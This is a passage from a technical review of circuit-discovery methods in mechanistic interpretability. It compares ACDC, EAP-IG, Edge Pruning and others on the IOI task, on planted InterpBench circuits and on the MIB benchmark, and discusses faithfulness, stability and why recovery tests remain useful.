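| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

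The faithfulness columns support Miller and colleagues' criticism. Edge Pruning's circuit scores furthest from a perfect 1 with averages and closest with three-name prompts. The manual circuit scores much better with averages, which Wang and colleagues used in their own tests, than with three-name prompts.

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that disagrees with one of the model's mistakes gives the right answer. The circuits do this on most of the prompts the model gets wrong, so they explain its failures poorly. This happened even though the three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output, not to give the right answer. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the most mistakes, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges.

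Mistakes are rare, so a search can drop the components behind them with little effect on its score, but this doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce mistakes less often than correct answers. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues gave mistakes half the total weight in ACDC's search, agreement on mistakes rose only from 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Close decisions don't fully explain the difference either. On IOI, it remained when the researchers compared prompts with similar gaps between the two names' logits.

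The researchers added 63 combinations of head and position to the manual circuit, which then reproduced 137 additional mistakes. Many of these mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with the equivalent for "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences the answer partly through heads already on the list, a route the original account of the circuit leaves out.

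This is good evidence that the list is incomplete as an account of the model's choices. A method that picks head 0.3, one of the useful additions, would lose precision. But the model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of prompts, and Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how it gets the answer right. Whether 0.3 belongs on the list depends on whether the circuit should explain all the model's choices, including its mistakes, or only how it gets the answer right.

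### Circuits that work without some known heads

A method might also miss heads because it found a different circuit that does the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies networks so small that the researchers could list every valid explanation. They found several error-free circuits in a single network, so the disagreement between them could not be due to an incomplete search.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask over the edges, then trained another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. On IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

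Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these circuits, unlike backup heads, are all available in normal operation, and that it is therefore a mistake to design recovery tests around a single correct answer.

The evidence for this stronger claim is mixed. Their accuracy measure only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one, so a circuit can score 100% without matching the model's logit difference. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, about chance for two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit worked independently in the intact model, it should have preserved the behaviour. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or other edges left in the model interfere with the second circuit.

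Different edges don't necessarily mean different heads either, because 1,158 edges can connect most of the model's 144 heads. Very small circuits are a bigger problem for recovery tests. Chen, Jin and colleagues found an IOI circuit with three edges, which can include only a few heads, so a method that returned it would recover almost none of the listed heads. For each of those three edges, they could also find a good circuit that left it out.

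*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) provides a more ordinary example of partial recovery. Its method selects a subgraph from one run of the model. It scores each connection between two tokens by multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector. Starting at the last token, it keeps the 15 strongest incoming connections, then does the same for the tokens at the other end of those connections, for four steps in all.

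On IOI in GPT-2 Small, switching off the selected connections lowered the logit difference by 5.30, compared with 0.13 for random sets of the same size. The selected set had the larger effect on all 100 prompts. But a large effect didn't mean that the method had found the whole circuit. On induction, the simpler task of continuing a repeated pattern, the method nearly always selected heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8, but only sometimes selected the known heads in later layers.

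Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that the selected connections carry far more attention than random ones, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Removal is also a weak test of completeness, because removing a single necessary connection can be enough to stop the behaviour. Their subgraphs affect the model's behaviour, but there is no evidence that they work as alternative circuits without the missing heads.

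### Why recovery tests are still useful

Seth and colleagues argue for reporting overlap alongside faithfulness because only overlap can distinguish the known circuit from an equally faithful one with different components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, when the correct circuit is known, the worse of two equally large circuits can even score higher on faithfulness.

Recovery is also harder to game. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to find circuits, warns that a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be an artefact of the reward. The paper therefore checks how many published components the circuit contains, because people found those without using that reward. It also checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random subgraph of the same size is not faithful.

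The IOI list is useful here because Wang and colleagues combined path patching with attention patterns, checks of the heads' weights and tests on random tokens. A method that only tries to preserve the logit difference is unlikely to find all these heads by accident. Missing name mover 9.9 is therefore more serious than missing backup head 9.0, which barely passed the minimality test.

Attention patterns are the least reliable part of this evidence. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, followed heads during the training of models with about a billion parameters. Heads that attend to the first token became important about 2 billion training tokens before their attention pattern formed. At one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp pattern, but removing them did no more damage than removing random heads.

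*MechRL* goes too far in claiming that recovering published components shows that a circuit captures the real mechanism. The manual list and many automated methods rely on similar interventions, often with the same sentence templates, so they can miss the same parts of the mechanism. On IOI, the manual, ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits all failed to reproduce more than 80% of the model's mistakes when the researchers used average outputs, and checking whether the circuits shared the same heads would not have revealed this.

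## How do the methods do when the right circuit is built in?

When a method misses a head on a list made by hand, the list may be wrong. Researchers can remove that doubt by building the circuit themselves, so they know which components belong to it. They either compile a program into a transformer's weights or train a transformer to implement a circuit they chose in advance.

### Compiling a program into weights

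Miller and colleagues retested two models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. The program that computes the share of "x" characters so far becomes a two-layer model. The first MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and head 1.0 averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "x a x", the model outputs 1, 0.5 and 0.67.

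Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with zero ablation on this model and on a three-layer one that reverses a list, and recovered both circuits perfectly. This is an easy test for a method that looks for heads, because one circuit has a single head and the other has two. They trained for 720 steps with a target of removing 92% of the edges on the first model, and for 6,000 steps with a target of 102% on the reversal model, where they had found it easy to penalize edges too little or too much with shorter training. Three older methods also recovered both circuits in Miller and colleagues' retest, so these two models can no longer be used to tell good methods from bad ones.

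Compiled models also differ from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share a direction in the residual stream. A method could do well on compiled models by exploiting these properties.

### Training a circuit into a model

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, such as one that removes repeated tokens or checks whether a word's length is odd. The other uses a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The trained models have up to four heads per layer, while the Tracr originals usually have one or two, so some heads have no part in the circuit. Each head in the original corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained model.

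The training method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), patches activations from a source input *s* into a run on a base input *b*. Let *P* be the compiled original, *M* the model in training, and *y*<sub>*b*</sub> the correct output for *b*. Write *M*(*b*; *U* ← *s*) for the output of *M* on *b* when component *U* has its value from *s*. For each pair of inputs, the training goes through three updates:

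1. Pick a component *V* of the original and patch both it and its counterpart *V′* in the new model. Adjust the new model's weights so that the two outputs agree:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \text{Loss}\big(P(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\; M(b;\, V' \leftarrow s)\big)$$

2. Pick a component *U* of the new model that has no counterpart, and patch it. The output should remain correct for *b*, so any change counts as an error:

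$$L_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

3. Run the new model without patching and penalize wrong answers:

$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b)\big)$$

The older method, interchange intervention training, lacks the second step. Suppose a model should compute 3*x* + 2 by adding the outputs of three components, A, B and C, and only A belongs to the circuit. A outputs 3*x* + 2, B outputs *x* and C outputs −*x*. B and C cancel, so the model gives 5 for *x* = 1. Patching A with its value for *x* = 4 gives 14, as in the original program, so the older method doesn't penalize the model. But patching B in the same way gives 8 instead of 5. The strictness loss penalizes this, which pushes B and C towards constant outputs.

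Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until patching a component in the circuit always had the intended effect and patching one outside it never changed the answer on validation inputs. The trained models look much more like ordinary networks than Tracr's do. On one task, the distribution of weights in an MLP had a KL divergence of 0.16 from that of a normally trained model, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr version.

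### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two forms of Subnetwork Probing, one that masks nodes and one that masks edges, on the 16 main models. They computed the area under the ROC curve for edges. The second column below gives the chance that a score drawn at random from ACDC's 16 is higher than one drawn at random from the other method's, with a tie counting as half.

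| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the node version of Subnetwork Probing. The node version was at a disadvantage because the researchers counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of its circuit. ACDC's advantage over the edge version was statistically significant but very small. The test found no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG (*p* = 0.10, 16 models), but this doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks.

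This order is almost the reverse of the one in Seth and colleagues' IOI test, where EAP found far more known heads than ACDC. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in the planted models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every answer was right. This may partly explain the reversal, since small gradients would hurt EAP but not ACDC, which doesn't use them. EAP's low scores may therefore reflect how the researchers planted the circuits more than a weakness that would matter in an ordinary language model.

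This also weakens their argument that InterpBench is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on large ones. The argument holds only if planted circuits are easier to find in every respect, and they may be harder to find for gradient methods.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also trained an IOI model with a known circuit for *MIB*, their benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts in language models. They score methods on this model by the area under the ROC curve for edges. For the benchmark's ordinary models, where no circuit is known for certain to be correct, they instead combine faithfulness scores from circuits of many sizes.

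### What planting removes

The InterpBench model with a planted IOI circuit has six layers with four heads each. The circuit has three steps: a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer, so the answer key identifies the layer for each step but not the heads within it. The key therefore can't replace the list of 26 heads in a test with a head budget.

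The model also lacks the redundancy that hides many of GPT-2 Small's IOI heads. Gupta and colleagues patched each component with its activation from another prompt and counted how often the answer changed:

| Model | Components in the circuit | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Planted IOI model | 48% to 100% | at most 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, average (first MLP excluded) | 2.8% | 0.9% |

In the planted model, a simple sweep would separate the components inside the circuit from those outside it without error. In GPT-2 Small, some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

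Redundancy is even less likely in the 69 models added after the comparison, because the revised strictness loss patches a random half of the idle components together, which discourages training from producing backups. This makes the answer key cleaner, but it also removes one of the main reasons methods miss known heads. A high score on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a backup name mover.

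Knowing for certain which components are in the circuit doesn't settle how well they should perform when isolated. SIIT allows idle components to add a constant, which zero ablation removes. In the model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, setting an idle component to zero changed the answer on a median of 75% of inputs. Replacing all idle components with their averages was a milder test for most models, but it still cut accuracy to as low as 63% on the 14 classification tasks. Accuracy fell to zero on the share-of-"x" task, where an answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. The circuit that the researchers built in could therefore fail a faithfulness test.

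### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, tests whether faithfulness can at least be used to pick the better of two circuits. It uses ten of the later InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms. The researchers left out the planted IOI model because they had no validated edge version of its circuit.

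The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge Subnetwork Probing with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed. They cut each of the resulting 1,680 circuits to exactly the size of its task's reference circuit, which is 963 edges for IOI and eight heads for acronyms. After removing duplicates, they compared circuits only within the same method and task, so differences in size or method can't explain the results.

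Each circuit *S* has two scores. Faithfulness, *F*, is the negative KL divergence between the output probabilities of the intact model and those of the circuit, averaged over 100 validation prompts. Behavioural agreement, *Q*, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts in which the circuit agrees with the intact model, mistakes included. For Greater-Than, *Q* is instead the share of answers that name a later year. To measure *Q*, the researchers always replace the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, using three such prompts for each test prompt. The circuit with the lower *Q* is the worse one, *W*, and the other is the better one, *B*. A pair counts as misranked if

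$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The two scores can disagree even on a single prompt. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and the circuit gives 0.49, with "John" getting the rest, the answer changes although the divergence is only 0.0008. If the model gives 0.99 and the circuit 0.60, the answer stays the same but the divergence is 0.46.

The table shows the share of pairs in which the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score. The last column shows the results of repeating the faithfulness test with zero ablation and the same *Q*.

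| Method | Published circuits, activations from other prompts | Planted circuits, activations from other prompts | Planted circuits, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% | 51.9% |
| Edge Subnetwork Probing | 13.2% | 16.2% | 38.9% |

These rates are not a ranking of the methods. EAP-IG's low rates on planted circuits come largely from ties, since its circuits reproduced every answer on seven of the ten tasks, so there was no worse circuit to choose. EAP's circuits matched at least 95% of the model's answers on eight tasks, but only 59% and 26% on the other two. With zero ablation, choosing between ACDC's circuits by faithfulness was about as unreliable as choosing at random.

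Most of the errors behind the published-circuit figures are small. Across the four methods, 959 of 5,316 pairs were misranked, with a median loss of 0.67 percentage points. On IOI, that is two answers out of 300, so a new sample of prompts could easily reverse many of these pairs. Only 36 pairs lost five points or more. Misranking rates were similar when scoring by logit difference (16.4%) or probability difference (17.6%) instead of KL divergence (18.0%).

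The planted circuits also show a problem with using *Q* to decide which circuit is better. On nine of the ten planted tasks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model more often on average than the planted circuit did, so *Q* ranks the true circuit as worse. The size limit makes this easier because the researchers had to keep every outgoing edge of each component to reproduce the planted computation, which turned one 30-edge circuit into 587 edges. A method allowed 587 edges can include many useful connections that the planted circuit leaves out. The researchers acknowledge that matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit has recovered the mechanism. Their misranking rates therefore measure errors about behaviour and don't show which circuit contains more of the right components.

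A separate experiment gives stronger evidence against zero ablation. The researchers damaged a reference circuit by replacing part of it, from one component to 75% of the circuit, with the same number of components from outside it. They then compared the damaged circuits with the original. On a planted model that swaps neighbouring items in a list, zero ablation gave the damaged circuit a higher faithfulness score than the planted one in 129 of 180 comparisons, even though the damaged circuit agreed with the model less often in those cases, by 61 percentage points on average. With activations from other prompts instead of zeros, this happened in only two of the 180 comparisons.

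The proposed explanation is that ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, which harms some circuits more than others. To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and amounted to at least half a percentage point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on prompts they had not used to choose the connections. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and counted a pair as corrected if any one of them worked, so 96% overstates how often any particular restoration would help. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections that all led into a single component.

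## Do the results hold for other prompts, samples and models?

Most recovery scores so far come from one sample of prompts in one model, GPT-2 Small. A new sample could change which heads reach the top *K*, and a new model could change which method does best. Researchers can test new prompts by running a method again, but testing other models is harder because few have a list of known heads to score against.

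### How much scores vary between prompts

A patching score is an average over many prompts, which hides how much a component's effect varies from one prompt to the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for the edges of GPT-2 Small on IOI and Greater-Than. For each edge, they divided the standard deviation of its scores, σ, by the size of their mean, μ, to get the coefficient of variation:

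$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

The coefficient of variation (CV) was often about 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with edge attribution patching (EAP), so EAP's gradient estimates add noise to effects that already vary.

A ranking can be reliable even when the CV is high, because averaging over *n* prompts reduces the typical error to about CV/√*n* of the mean. With a CV of 1 and 100 prompts, each average is off by about 10%. If two edges have true effects of 1.00 and 1.05 and their errors are independent, the ranking puts them in the wrong order about 37% of the time, but it almost never does so if the true effects are 1 and 2. Sampling noise should therefore mostly affect components close to the cutoff, which in a recovery test means the last few places in the budget.

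Méloux and colleagues then reran EAP-IG on altered data and compared the resulting circuits. They used the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Some of the altered datasets were bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original examples, so each sample repeated some examples and left out about 37% of them.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard overlap of edges | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
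|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples (100) | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues take the table to mean that circuits depend heavily on the exact examples but less on the wording. But sampling noise alone can't explain the gap between the first two rows, because two new datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. The last row also covers fewer tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

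The smallest overlaps in the study come partly from very small circuits. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the method gave circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071. Each circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained the model well. The Greater-Than result is harder to dismiss, because two circuits that each agreed with the model on about 80% of prompts shared only three of their 35 distinct edges. Their overlap was 0.086, well below the maximum of 0.36 possible for circuits of 10 and 28 edges.

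Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. None of the averages in the table reaches 0.8. But their measure treats all edges as equally important, and they acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core even if its other edges vary. They also measured the overlap of edges rather than known heads, so overlap could fall without changing the recall of known heads.

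### Components that turn up for every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked at consistency one prompt at a time. They used six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit, *C*<sub>*i*</sub>. The task's circuit, *S*, consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. They then measured how much of an average prompt's circuit the task circuit covers:

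$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. Let Δ(*A*, *B*) be the fall in accuracy on task *A* after removing the circuit for task *B*. The specificity gap for *A* is

$$\Delta(A, A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta(A, B)$$

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm as removing the task's own.

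| Components scored | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made up of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani removed components by setting their outputs to zero, and they reached the same conclusions when they replaced the outputs with averages instead.

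Whole MLPs account for much of the consistency. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLPs. The other three were heads. Head 4.10 attends mainly to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attend to whatever is relevant in the prompt, regardless of the task. High reuse in this study is therefore weak evidence that a ranking of heads alone would be consistent.

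The low specificity matters for recovery tests because a method could return a known IOI head for reasons unrelated to IOI. It also weakens the case that the overlap Merullo and colleagues found between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits reflects a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that shared components don't prove a shared algorithm if unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, share them too. A simple control would be to run the method on an unrelated task and count how many heads from the IOI list it returns.

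The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The two methods can't both be good approximations of activation patching if their circuits differ this much, but the comparison doesn't show which is closer.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

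When two samples of prompts give different circuits, the model may process the prompts differently, or the search may have picked different parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* separates these possibilities by running each circuit on the other's prompts. The experiments use five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. (The toy networks in which researchers could list every valid circuit come from separate work by Méloux and colleagues in 2025.)

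The task was to copy a word. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model was supposed to continue with the target. The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, or from all four bands as a control. They took three samples for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on each sample, which gave 75 circuits.

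Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band, and in the smallest it was 0.763 and 0.795. Drawing new words of the same frequency therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words.

These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. On new samples from the same band, a circuit's accuracy was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own sample. The researchers also took the edges that ACDC had found in only one condition, added them to the core (the edges found in all five conditions), and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition where ACDC found them, so the edges were not specialised for the words that had led ACDC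 to select them. Between 87% and 93% of these single-condition edges appeared in only one of the three samples.

Previous-token heads were over-represented in the core in all five models, and induction heads were over-represented in the three largest. The core included every head that the researchers had labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1B, and seven of the eight in Pythia-410M. Together, these two types of head find the word to copy. Heads that attend mainly to the start of the text were under-represented. These results are encouraging for tests that count heads, because the heads that matter most for copying recurred even though many edges did not.

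But the core alone was not enough for the task, keeping 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. Keeping the edges that most runs select is therefore a better rule than keeping only those that every run selects. The same rule would suit a head budget, with the method run on several samples and heads ranked by how many of the circuits include them.

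In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. This is probably because the rarer words gave larger circuits that contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again differed between frequency bands but worked across them. In four of the five models, the circuits found with common words transferred better on this task.

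The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for the two rules. With the same procedure, they then found circuits that differed in their edges and in what they could do.

### One circuit that combines several mechanisms

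The opposite error is also possible, because a method that averages its scores over a dataset returns one circuit even if the model processes the examples in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt places several objects in boxes and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

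| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, while the remaining 2% are in neither. The method had combined two circuits into one, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this.

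A dataset for a single task could hide the same problem. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, keeping the question the same but changing the number of people, the grammar or the kind of name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on a related variant, counting a failure only if the loss in faithfulness was larger than sampling noise. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

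The IOI results were worse than average. Only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions. In GPT-2 Small, six of the seven pairs transferred in only one direction and one in neither. A circuit for one IOI template may therefore fail on another, even in GPT-2 Small, the model with the best-known circuit.

This seems to conflict with Nainani and colleagues' finding that altered IOI prompts use all the same heads. But they also found extra connections, and Rai and colleagues compared circuits by their connections. A circuit could contain the right heads and still fail on a new template because it lacks those extra connections. A simpler explanation for one-way transfer than two mechanisms is that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

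Edge overlap poorly predicted which pairs would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. As in the Pythia experiments, researchers had to run the circuits on each other's prompts to learn whether a difference in structure mattered.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method records which edges matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar records using a standard clustering algorithm, and then finds one circuit per group. On a mixture of IOI and sequence copying in GPT-2 Small, it formed seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. But for the other 129 pairs, its groups did not consistently show more structure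 than random ones. The researchers also had to specify how many variants each single-task dataset contained, which they would not know in practice.

The sorting step could help with a head budget too. If a head matters a lot on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest, averaging over all the prompts cuts its score to a tenth, and it may drop out of the top *K*. Ranking heads within each group would keep its score high in the group where it matters.

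### Models without a list of known heads

Even without known heads, researchers can check whether a method finds similar circuits from different random samples of a task. Seth and colleagues include this check in CircuitKIT, measuring the Jaccard overlap between the circuits and the rank correlation between their scores. They describe the circuits from the three EAP methods as highly stable. They also ran EAP-IG on two tasks in each of six model families.

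The size of the circuits affects how to interpret such an overlap. If two circuits each contain a random share *p* of the model's components, their expected overlap is about

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The tests across six families kept 70% of the heads and MLPs, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.54, compared with about 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the components. The same overlap is therefore much weaker evidence of stability for the larger circuits, and the minimum of 0.8 proposed by Méloux and colleagues would be far easier to meet. Even perfect stability does not prove that a method is correct, because a method that always returned the last few layers would have an overlap of 1 on every model and task.

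Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare methods by faithfulness across several models and tasks. Besides the small model with a planted IOI circuit, it uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The four tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about the colour of an object and one about school science, from the ARC dataset. They chose the multiple-choice tasks partly because researchers had hardly studied them, so it was less likely that anyone had tuned a method on them. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but no more than 9% on any other task, so a benchmark that covers harder behaviour has to use models without an established list of heads.

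Every prompt in MIB comes with fixed corrupted versions, because changing the corruption changes what a method looks for. MIB also scores methods on a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

MIB scores a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. With *f*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>) as the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share *k* of the edges, the two scores are

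$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, and lower is better. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might favour the right name more strongly than the model does, with a faithfulness of, say, 1.2. The excess over 1 improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding heads that support a behaviour, while CMD is suited to finding every head that affects it.

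Both scores, as defined, give little weight to small circuits. Half the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only about 5% comes from circuits with fewer than 5%. Suppose one method has a perfect faithfulness of 1 at every circuit size, while another has a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% onwards. Their CPRs would be 0.999 and 0.965, even though the second method would be useless for anyone who wants a circuit with 1% of the edges. A high MIB ranking is therefore limited evidence that a method would do well on a small head budget.

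Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and mask learning did best at locating circuits. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB. In that paper's copying experiments, however, EAP-IG did much worse than ACDC. When the two methods' circuits were the same size, ACDC's circuits were 88% to 96% accurate in the four larger Pythia models, while EAP-IG's were 2% to 15% accurate. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover about half of the model's accuracy.

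Part of this gap may arise because the researchers kept the highest-scoring edges without the search that Hanna and colleagues use to avoid edges with no route to the output. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method's rank on one task will hold on another. EAP-IG also found far more known heads than ACDC in CircuitKIT's IOI test, so a researcher who relied on that test would have chosen the method that did worse on copying in Pythia.

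### Circuits that a language model can recall

Some newer systems use a language model agent to plan and run the experiments. The agent may have memorized the IOI heads from published research, as the response in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* suggested, so high recall could come from memorization instead of the experiments.

New prompts don't stop an agent from reciting the published heads from memory. MIB's private IOI set has new names and objects, but GPT-2 Small's circuit still has the same heads. An experimenter could instead reorder the heads within each layer. This changes their numbering but not what the model computes, because a layer adds its heads' outputs together. An agent that recited "9.6" would then probably name the wrong head, but an agent could still find the name mover under its new number by running patching experiments.

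Reordering leaves each head in its original layer, so an agent could still gain an advantage by remembering that the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. A newly planted circuit removes this advantage too, as long as the experimenter assigns the components at random and keeps the answer key private. For an ordinary model, the experimenter could use a behaviour with no published circuit, but would then have to identify the heads by hand before scoring the agent.
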